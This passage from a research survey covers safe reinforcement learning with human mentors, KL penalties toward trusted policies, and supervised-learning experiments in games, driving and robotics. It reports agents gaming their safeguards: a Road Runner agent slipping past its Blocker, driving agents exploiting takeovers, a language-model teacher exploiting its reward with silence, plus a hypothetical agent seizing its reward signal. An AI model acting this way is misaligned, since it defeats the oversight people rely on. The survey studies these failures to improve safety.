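where L is a constant. Borrowing the mentor's answer from a nearby state can thus do only a little harm. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot should call for much the same treatment. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail unless the description of the state placed the two spots far apart.

Even with this assumption, the general answer is no. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even when the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty, because the mentor's policy may be so irregular that no number of past answers is enough to predict the next one.

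A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that the worst possible sequence of inputs can force on the best possible learner. Some very simple classes don't meet this condition, such as drivers who brake whenever the gap to the next car is below some personal limit. An adversary can always present a gap halfway between the longest one at which the driver braked and the shortest at which she didn't, so the learner can keep making mistakes forever. For such classes, the theorem requires a finite VC dimension, which is a weaker limit on the variety of policies, and some randomness in the inputs so that they cannot keep landing on the boundary.

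### How the agent decides to ask

In their follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues give a general recipe.

1. An ordinary learning algorithm, trained on the mentor's earlier answers, proposes an action.
2. Among the unfamiliar states in which the agent asked for help, it finds the nearest one where the mentor took that same action.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold r, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.
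4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

A mistake can happen only in step 4, where the learner takes an action that the mentor chose in a situation within distance r of the current one. By local generalization, each mistake adds at most L × r to the risk, so M mistakes add at most L × r × M. For example, if L is 1, r is 0.001 and the learner makes 20 mistakes, the added risk is at most 2%. Designers choose a smaller r for longer runs. The expected number of mistakes grows more slowly than r shrinks, so the total added risk approaches zero as runs get longer.

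To get this guarantee, the agent has to ask a very large number of questions. If n numbers describe each state and a run lasts T steps, the share of steps on which the agent asks falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a question, 1 million steps | Steps needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
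| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds barely improve on asking the mentor constantly when n is large. Their agent starts with no knowledge. They expect that an initial set of recorded data would reduce the number of questions considerably, because the mentor's answers would no longer have to cover the whole space, but they leave this for future work. Demonstrations would then have a clear role even in a method whose safety comes from the mentor.

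The proof assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy, giving the same answer whenever the same state comes up, no matter how much time has passed. A real human would break this assumption first, because people are not that consistent. The agent also has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, a problem that remains unsolved.

### Adding reward

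The follow-up also covers tasks in which the agent has to earn reward and some actions are irreversible. The comparison with the mentor is strict because each makes a separate run from the same start and nobody resets the agent. If the agent ruins its prospects early on, its reward suffers at every later step.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, when rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the agent's shortfall in reward over T steps is at most T + 1 times its total added risk. Over 10,000 steps, an added risk of 0.02 reduces the total reward by at most about 200. The proof works because the algorithm does not use the risks, so its safety guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including definitions that count departures from the states the mentor would reach. An agent that is safe under all of these definitions must reach much the same states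 as the mentor, and so earns much the same reward.

The guarantee is only about matching the mentor. The agent never observes rewards, so it cannot discover that another policy earns more. Trained by the cautious human, the cart would approach 9 moves per trip and never look for the 7-move route. Kosoy's agent would look for it, but her proof requires a finite number of states, a short list of hypotheses and an advisor who never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and a mentor who sometimes errs, but give up the prospect of improving on the mentor.

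### The KL penalty

The other kind of protection needs no mentor on call. It lets the agent pursue reward but charges it for moving away from a trusted policy. The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For an agent's policy π and a trusted policy β in a single state,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a))

where the sum runs over the actions. Suppose a human driver at a yellow light brakes 99% of the time and accelerates 1% of the time.

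| Agent brakes | Agent accelerates | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.61 |
| 0% | 100% | 4.61 |

If the human never accelerated, any chance of the agent accelerating would make the KL divergence infinite. This makes the measure attractive for safety, because an agent with a finite KL can never do what the trusted policy never does.

Designers can subtract λ × KL from the reward, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then multiplies the human's odds for an action by e^(d/λ), where d is the extra reward the action brings. Suppose the human brakes 99% of the time and takes another action 1% of the time. With λ at 1, the other action's probability rises to 2.7% if it is worth 1 more than braking, and to 99.6% if it is worth 10 more. A fixed penalty therefore can't keep the agent close to the human's behavior when the extra reward is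 large enough. Designers can instead set a maximum KL for a whole episode.

Other measures of closeness give less protection. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1 on this distance, an agent could give a 10% probability to a fatal action that the human never takes.

Reward guarantees for copied policies require the human to earn high reward, as well as or instead of being safe. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses behaviour cloning on the assumption that the expert's expected reward is close to the best possible. A slow, careful driver could be safe but would not meet this assumption.

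### Language models and human writing

The best-known use of the KL penalty is in training language models. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model first learns to predict human-written text, which is large-scale behaviour cloning. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers that receive a high reward, for instance from a second model trained to predict human ratings. Such a reward only roughly matches what people want, and the KL penalty makes the model less likely to adopt strange behaviour that gets a high reward.

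In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) stated that all the leading language models of the time were trained in this way, but argued that the method would stop working for more capable agents. They objected that the penalty refers to a model that has learned to imitate humans, rather than to the human's own policy, which nobody can write down.

### Close to the imitator, far from the human

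Staying close to a good imitator does not guarantee that an agent stays close to the human, because an imitator that gives high probability to what humans do may also give some probability to what they never do. Suppose humans never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence from the human to the imitator is only about 0.005. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has a KL divergence of 0 to the imitator, but its KL divergence to the human is infinite.

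Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal imitator, which considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the human's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs.

1. Take any program that explains the human's behaviour so far. Choose a simple event that has never happened before.
2. Write a second program that behaves like the first until the event happens and then pursues reward as effectively as possible.
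3. The two programs have made identical predictions up to now, so no amount of past data can favour either of them.
4. The second program is only slightly longer, so the imitator has to give it some weight. If it is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the weight of the first.
5. After the event, the agent can adopt the second program's behaviour. This costs it a KL of about 20 bits, or 14 in the units of the table above, however long it goes on.

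The result holds no matter how safe the human was, because even error-free demonstrations cannot show what the human would have done in a situation that never arose. More demonstrations hardly help. As simple events occur, the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes longer to describe, but the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

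The argument is alarming only under two further assumptions, that near-maximal reward is harmful and that the agent is clever enough to find a strategy that achieves it. Cohen and colleagues find the first plausible for an agent that could seize control of its own reward signal. Neither assumption is about the human, so the human cannot violate them. The weakest point is the assumption that the imitator considers every possible program, which no real system does.

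### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral, without further training, played the student and also served as the trusted policy. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1, and each episode lasted 256 tokens. With an ordinary penalty, either the reward outweighed it or the agent learned nothing, so the researchers built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 per episode.

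With both budgets, the agent drifted towards saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short, empty turns leave room for many such replies. The agent used most of its budget at the start to establish the pattern. After that, staying silent used very little, because Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With the larger budget, the agent also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies.

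A KL of 10 corresponds to an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly gives empty replies. So the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's transcripts to the agent's in 89% of pairs when the agent had a KL budget of 20, and in 85% when the budget was 10.

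The total budget for an episode is a better guide to the risk than the average per token, because longer conversations did not weaken the effect and silence became more frequent with the larger budget. A budget of 10 over 256 tokens looks very strict as an average, at less than 0.04 per token.

The experiment was small, with three runs for the larger budget and four for the smaller, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The behavior at issue, a teacher staying silent, is rude rather than dangerous. The experiment also did not test one step of the theory, that strategies with near-maximal reward tend to be simple. It does show that an agent can stay within a tight budget while behaving in a way that the people it was modeled on almost certainly would not.

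### An imitator that admits doubt

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator so that it keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. Suppose three models put the chance that the driver accelerates at 2%, 1% and 0%, and the chance that she brakes at 98%, 99% and 100%. The imitator then accelerates with probability 0% and brakes with probability 98%. The remaining 2% is the probability that it asks the human for help.

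If one of the plausible models is correct, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. Staying close to the imitator is then at least as strict as staying close to the human, and the learner still cannot do anything the human never does. Cohen and others showed earlier that requests for help become rare over time. The penalty works properly only if a mentor is available to answer those requests, so the method relies on both kinds of protection.

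Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic task. Training several networks and comparing them might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks could all overlook the same danger. Cohen and colleagues also accept that restricting inhuman behaviour limits how far the agent can surpass people.

Here too, the first requirement a real human would break is that the probability of a fatal action be exactly zero. Suppose a human takes some fatal action once in a billion episodes, and the agent measures its KL divergence from that human's true policy rather than an imitator's. A KL budget of 1 per episode allows the agent to take the action in about 6% of episodes, and a budget of 20, the larger one in the teacher experiment, allows it in 97%.

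## What happened when agents learned under human supervision?

Mathematical guarantees for agents with a mentor depend on assumptions that no real person fully meets. Experiments have to use the supervisors available, and their results show how many errors those supervisors miss and how much of a person's time supervision takes.

### Blocking dangerous moves in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues ran an early test of learning under human supervision in 2017. Their agents started untrained, with no demonstrations, so a human had to prevent errors from the first frame.

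1. For 4.5 hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the human replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
2. A neural network, the Blocker, learned from these decisions to predict which actions the human would block.
3. The Blocker then took over from the human for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

The researchers preferred blocking safe actions to missing a catastrophe. They could set the Blocker to stop any slightly suspicious action, then relax it until the agent could learn the game.

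Nothing that happens in an Atari game is a real disaster, so the researchers chose an outcome to forbid in each game. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on the first level.

Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a human and then the Blocker supervised them, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths per frame fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

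Part of the problem in Road Runner was that an agent could score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where it scored more than on the unfamiliar second level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker failed to stop this, probably because its training data included nothing similar, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The 0.0001 figure comes from a later Blocker, trained after the researchers had corrected its labels.

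An agent that tries random variations and keeps whatever earns more reward is in effect searching for gaps in its safeguard. The early Blocker had a very low death rate at first, so a shorter experiment would have made it look much safer than it was.

### Why the Blocker had to stay

Even after mastering Pong, the agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone about once in 100 episodes. Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent sampled its actions from a probability distribution, so it would occasionally pick an unlikely one. It was also still training and might be forgetting what it had learned. They switched off each factor in turn and counted the attempts per episode.

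| How the agent chooses | Training continues | Training stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while training continued, but stopping the training did. This points to catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses earlier learning as it learns new things. In the fully trained agent, the probability of a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten.

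In Pong, agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them never stopped causing them, because they had to repeat the error from time to time to relearn how bad it was. A policy copied from safe demonstrations could become unsafe in the same way, particularly if the demonstrations are dropped from the training data after the hand-over.

The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the zone. But the rule was simple, and all three games used only locally avoidable catastrophes, which a human can prevent at the last moment without any skill at the game. The results don't show whether blocking would work for errors that a supervisor has to catch much earlier.

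### How long a person has to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per frame, N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of frames watched for each such attempt. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The figure is low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that already avoided the zone this well would have taken 111 days of watching around the clock.

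Combining demonstrations with blocking, which Saunders and colleagues suggest could be valuable, makes the Blocker harder to train. A good starting policy rarely attempts an error, so it gives the Blocker few examples to learn from. By their formula, the safer the starting policy, the longer the human has to watch before the Blocker can take over.

Harder games would take even longer to supervise. In Montezuma's Revenge, the explorer can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would have to supervise them for a year or more. At 0.8 seconds per frame, 100 million frames would take two and a half years without a break.

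One suggestion is to call the human only when the agent nears danger or enters unfamiliar territory, though the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Another is to use agents that seek out catastrophes early, while the human is there to block them. Faster learning alone may not help, because an agent that quickly learns to avoid an error also quickly stops providing examples of it.

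### A programmed parent

In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), the agent decides when to ask for help. Before a move, it can offer a "parent" two options, and the parent picks one or rejects both. The agent always asks in new surroundings. Once it has asked f times in the same surroundings, it asks again with probability pᶠ. After three questions, that probability is 12.5% if p is 0.5 and 97% if p is 0.99.

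The agent can also show pairs of recorded clips to the parent afterwards and learn which clip in each pair the parent prefers. Frye and Feige tested these options on a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs, each lasting until the agent had learned the best policy.

| Method | Deaths | Questions before a move | Comparisons afterwards |
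|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparisons only | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Questions, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Questions, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The parent gave about 50 answers in both the comparisons-only runs and the most cautious runs. The agent died 47 times in the comparisons-only runs, where the answers came after it had acted, and less than once on average in the most cautious runs, where they came before. It still died occasionally because even the cautious agent sometimes acts on its own partly trained policy without asking.

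Frye and Feige also wanted the agent to outperform its parent. In a second grid, the agent waters plants that keep drying out. The parent's own strategy is to walk clockwise round the garden, which waters about 2 plants in 10 steps. At first the parent compares single steps, and it prefers an anticlockwise step if that waters an extra plant. The agent then presents clips of two, three and finally four steps, so the parent also sees the benefits of a move. The parent only has to recognise a better result, without understanding the agent's plan. After 1,000 comparisons at each length, the agent's score was close to the best possible.

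In both tests the parent was a program that calculated the exact value of every option. The experiments therefore show that the method can work with perfect feedback, but they don't test the effect of human mistakes or measure how much human time the method would take. Frye and Feige say that future tests should drop the assumption of perfect feedback.

### Driving with a guardian

Two studies tested supervision in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. Both measured collisions separately from the share of trips that reached their destination.

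*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced EGPO, a method in which a guardian takes control whenever the agent chooses an action that the guardian would be very unlikely to take. In the main experiments, the guardian was a driving policy that the researchers had trained beforehand, not a person. The agent trained for the equivalent of about 11 hours of driving, with almost no collisions. When it then drove alone on new roads, it was safer than the guardian but still far from safe. It reached its destination 85% of the time and averaged 0.56 collisions per trip, compared with 86% and 1.26 for the guardian.

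A clone of the same guardian had 0.13 collisions per trip, but it drove at 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for the EGPO agent, and completed 57% of its trips. Timid driving can therefore look better than competent driving if only collisions are counted, and the success rate alone can miss crashes.

Peng and colleagues also derive a limit on the risk during training. If the guardian's chance of an unsafe action is at most ε per step, then

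expected unsafe outcomes ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

Here γ discounts later outcomes, η is the lowest probability at which the guardian lets an action pass, and K measures the range of actions it allows. The first factor, ε/(1 − γ), is the limit on risk when the guardian drives alone. With γ at 0.99, η at 0.05 and K at 1, the second factor is 120, so the limit for supervised learning is 120 times as high. It is zero only if ε is zero. The proof also assumes that probability densities never exceed 1, which may not be true for continuous actions such as steering. In the experiments, weaker guardians led to more collisions in training, which supports the general relationship.

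In a small additional trial, a human supervised the agent on a single map. The agent had about 6 collisions in 15,000 training steps, and once trained it completed 90% of its test trips. A standard safe-learning algorithm had about 450 collisions in 185,000 steps. Much of this difference comes from the shorter training, but the supervised agent also had about one-sixth as many collisions per step.

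Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, put a person at a steering wheel for their main experiment. Their method, HACO, gives the agent no reward, so it learns only from when the human takes over and what the human does. One person supervised each run of about 50 minutes and drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or 28%.

| Driver | Collisions in training | Per 1,000 training steps | Collisions per test trip | Test trips completed |
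|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | 0.16 | 98% |
| Clone of an hour of human driving | – | – | 1.00 | 1% |
| Standard algorithm with a collision penalty | 2,768 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 82% |
| HACO | 30 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 83% |

While learning, the HACO agent had about a hundredth as many collisions as the agent that learned by crashing, mostly because it needed far fewer steps. It still collided about once every 100 seconds, even with a person watching throughout. Once it drove alone, it was no safer than the other agent and had about five times as many collisions as the human.

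A policy cloned from an hour of skilled human driving almost never reached its destination, so skilled demonstrations do not guarantee a good starting policy. The clone in the EGPO study did much better, but it had about seven times as much data, all of it generated by a program, so comparing the two results cannot show whether the amount of data or its source mattered more.

Both studies also found that agents can exploit their supervisor. When nothing discouraged interventions, the agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, because the supervisor then took over and drove well. Without the supervisor, it never completed a trip. Li and colleagues tried a fixed penalty for each intervention, and the agent learned not to move at all. People react late, so the penalty sometimes fell on an action that was already correcting the mistake. HACO instead bases the penalty on how much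 the human's action differs from the agent's. Its agents still drove slowly and yielded too often, which Li and colleagues attribute to supervisors braking to get out of dangerous situations.

### Robots that start with demonstrations

Recent robot studies come closer to starting from a human's example. Many build on a system called HIL-SERL or compare their results with it. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used HIL-SERL for tasks such as inserting computer parts and fitting a timing belt.

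1. An operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations by remote control.
2. The robot practises and learns by reinforcement learning. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from practice.
3. The operator takes over when the robot gets stuck or heads for a state from which it cannot recover. These corrections join both sets of data.

The robot uses the demonstrations as training data but does not learn to imitate them before it acts, so it may move almost at random early on. Luo and colleagues rely on a low-level controller to make this safe, so part of the protection comes from a hardcoded safe algorithm.

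Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt task took 6. During training, the operator took over less and less, and eventually not at all. The trained robot succeeded in all 100 test runs of each task. Policies trained by imitation, mostly with the same amount of demonstrations and corrections, had an average success rate of 49.7%.

Human demonstrations and corrections both mattered. In three tasks that Luo and colleagues examined more closely, the robot never succeeded without demonstrations or corrections. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted a memory card 48% of the time, never assembled a car dashboard, and always flipped an object in a pan. For whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, Luo and colleagues used 30 demonstrations and no corrections, because correcting the robot live was impractical.

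Luo and colleagues report success, speed and interventions, but give no count of collisions or excessive forces. They do report that the computer they assembled started up and that training did not damage its delicate parts, which is encouraging but informal evidence. The evidence of reliability is also limited, because 100 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, by the 3/n formula.

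### Interventions are not safety errors

People often take control for reasons other than safety, so the share of time they spend in control doesn't reliably measure danger. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL for the labour that continuous intervention requires. Of the problems it describes, only a robot arm that may hit an obstacle is a safety problem. The others are an arm that oscillates around one spot and one that keeps moving away from its target.

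*Q-OIL* (2026) reports that eight people supervising a simulated robot tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. These comparisons concern progress on the task, so they don't show how well the same people would have prevented an accident.

The same supervisor may also intervene at different times when watching the same failure. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second, between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, enough time for a robot hand moving at 20 centimetres per second to travel 66 centimetres.

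Their learning method allows for this inconsistency by estimating a range of possible outcomes for each action and choosing the action whose bad outcomes are least bad. It also treats safety separately from success, but only in simulation, where an attempt ends if the robot leaves the workspace, moves too fast or collides with itself. A violation subtracts 1 point and a success adds 10. The real robots get no such penalty because, Zhang and colleagues explain, violations are not allowed in practice.

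Some operators deliberately wait before intervening. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends full human control for the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot strays badly, the operator should let it explore until time runs out. The operator should demonstrate the whole task again only after five failures in a row. The paper found that leaving the robot alone often worked better than frequent guidance. This is sensible only because separate safety boundaries limit where the robot can go. Without them, a supervisor should step in when the robot seriously departs from the demonstrations.

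Programs have begun to make some of the corrections that human supervisors used to make. *UniIntervene* (2026), the predecessor of *UniIntervene++*, reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and an 8.6% higher success rate on five real tasks. Fewer human interventions save labour, but the robot may still attempt as many dangerous actions, with a program correcting them instead of a person. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which starts each of its five real tasks from 20 successful demonstrations, likewise measures success, intervention and efficiency.

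### The studies side by side

Control passes gradually in these studies, so the table counts the end of live supervision as the hand-over.

| Study | Starting policy | Supervisor and time | Safety errors before the hand-over | Safety errors after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Untrained | Human, 4.5 hours | None in Pong or Space Invaders | None in Pong or Space Invaders; 1 death per 10,000 frames in Road Runner, with the Blocker active |
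| Frye and Feige, water grid | Untrained | Program, 49 answers | 0.6 deaths per run | Not reported |
| Peng and colleagues, main experiment | Untrained | Program, about 11 hours of driving | Almost none | 0.56 collisions per trip |
| Peng and colleagues, human trial | Untrained | Human, 15,000 steps | About 6 collisions | 0.12 collisions per trip |
| Li and colleagues | Untrained | Human, 50 minutes | About 30 collisions | 0.79 collisions per trip |
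| Luo and colleagues | Untrained except for vision, with 20–30 demonstrations as data | Human, 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks | Not reported | Not reported; every test run succeeded |

The studies that counted safety errors all started with untrained agents, while HIL-SERL started with demonstrations and counted successes. None of them trained an agent to imitate an error-free human, let it continue learning by reinforcement, and recorded its safety errors from the moment it took over from the human.

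The supervision times look modest because each person supervised a narrow task, such as playing one video game or inserting one part. If a robot needed two hours of supervision for each of 500 household tasks, someone would have to supervise it for 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, even if no task had to be taught twice.
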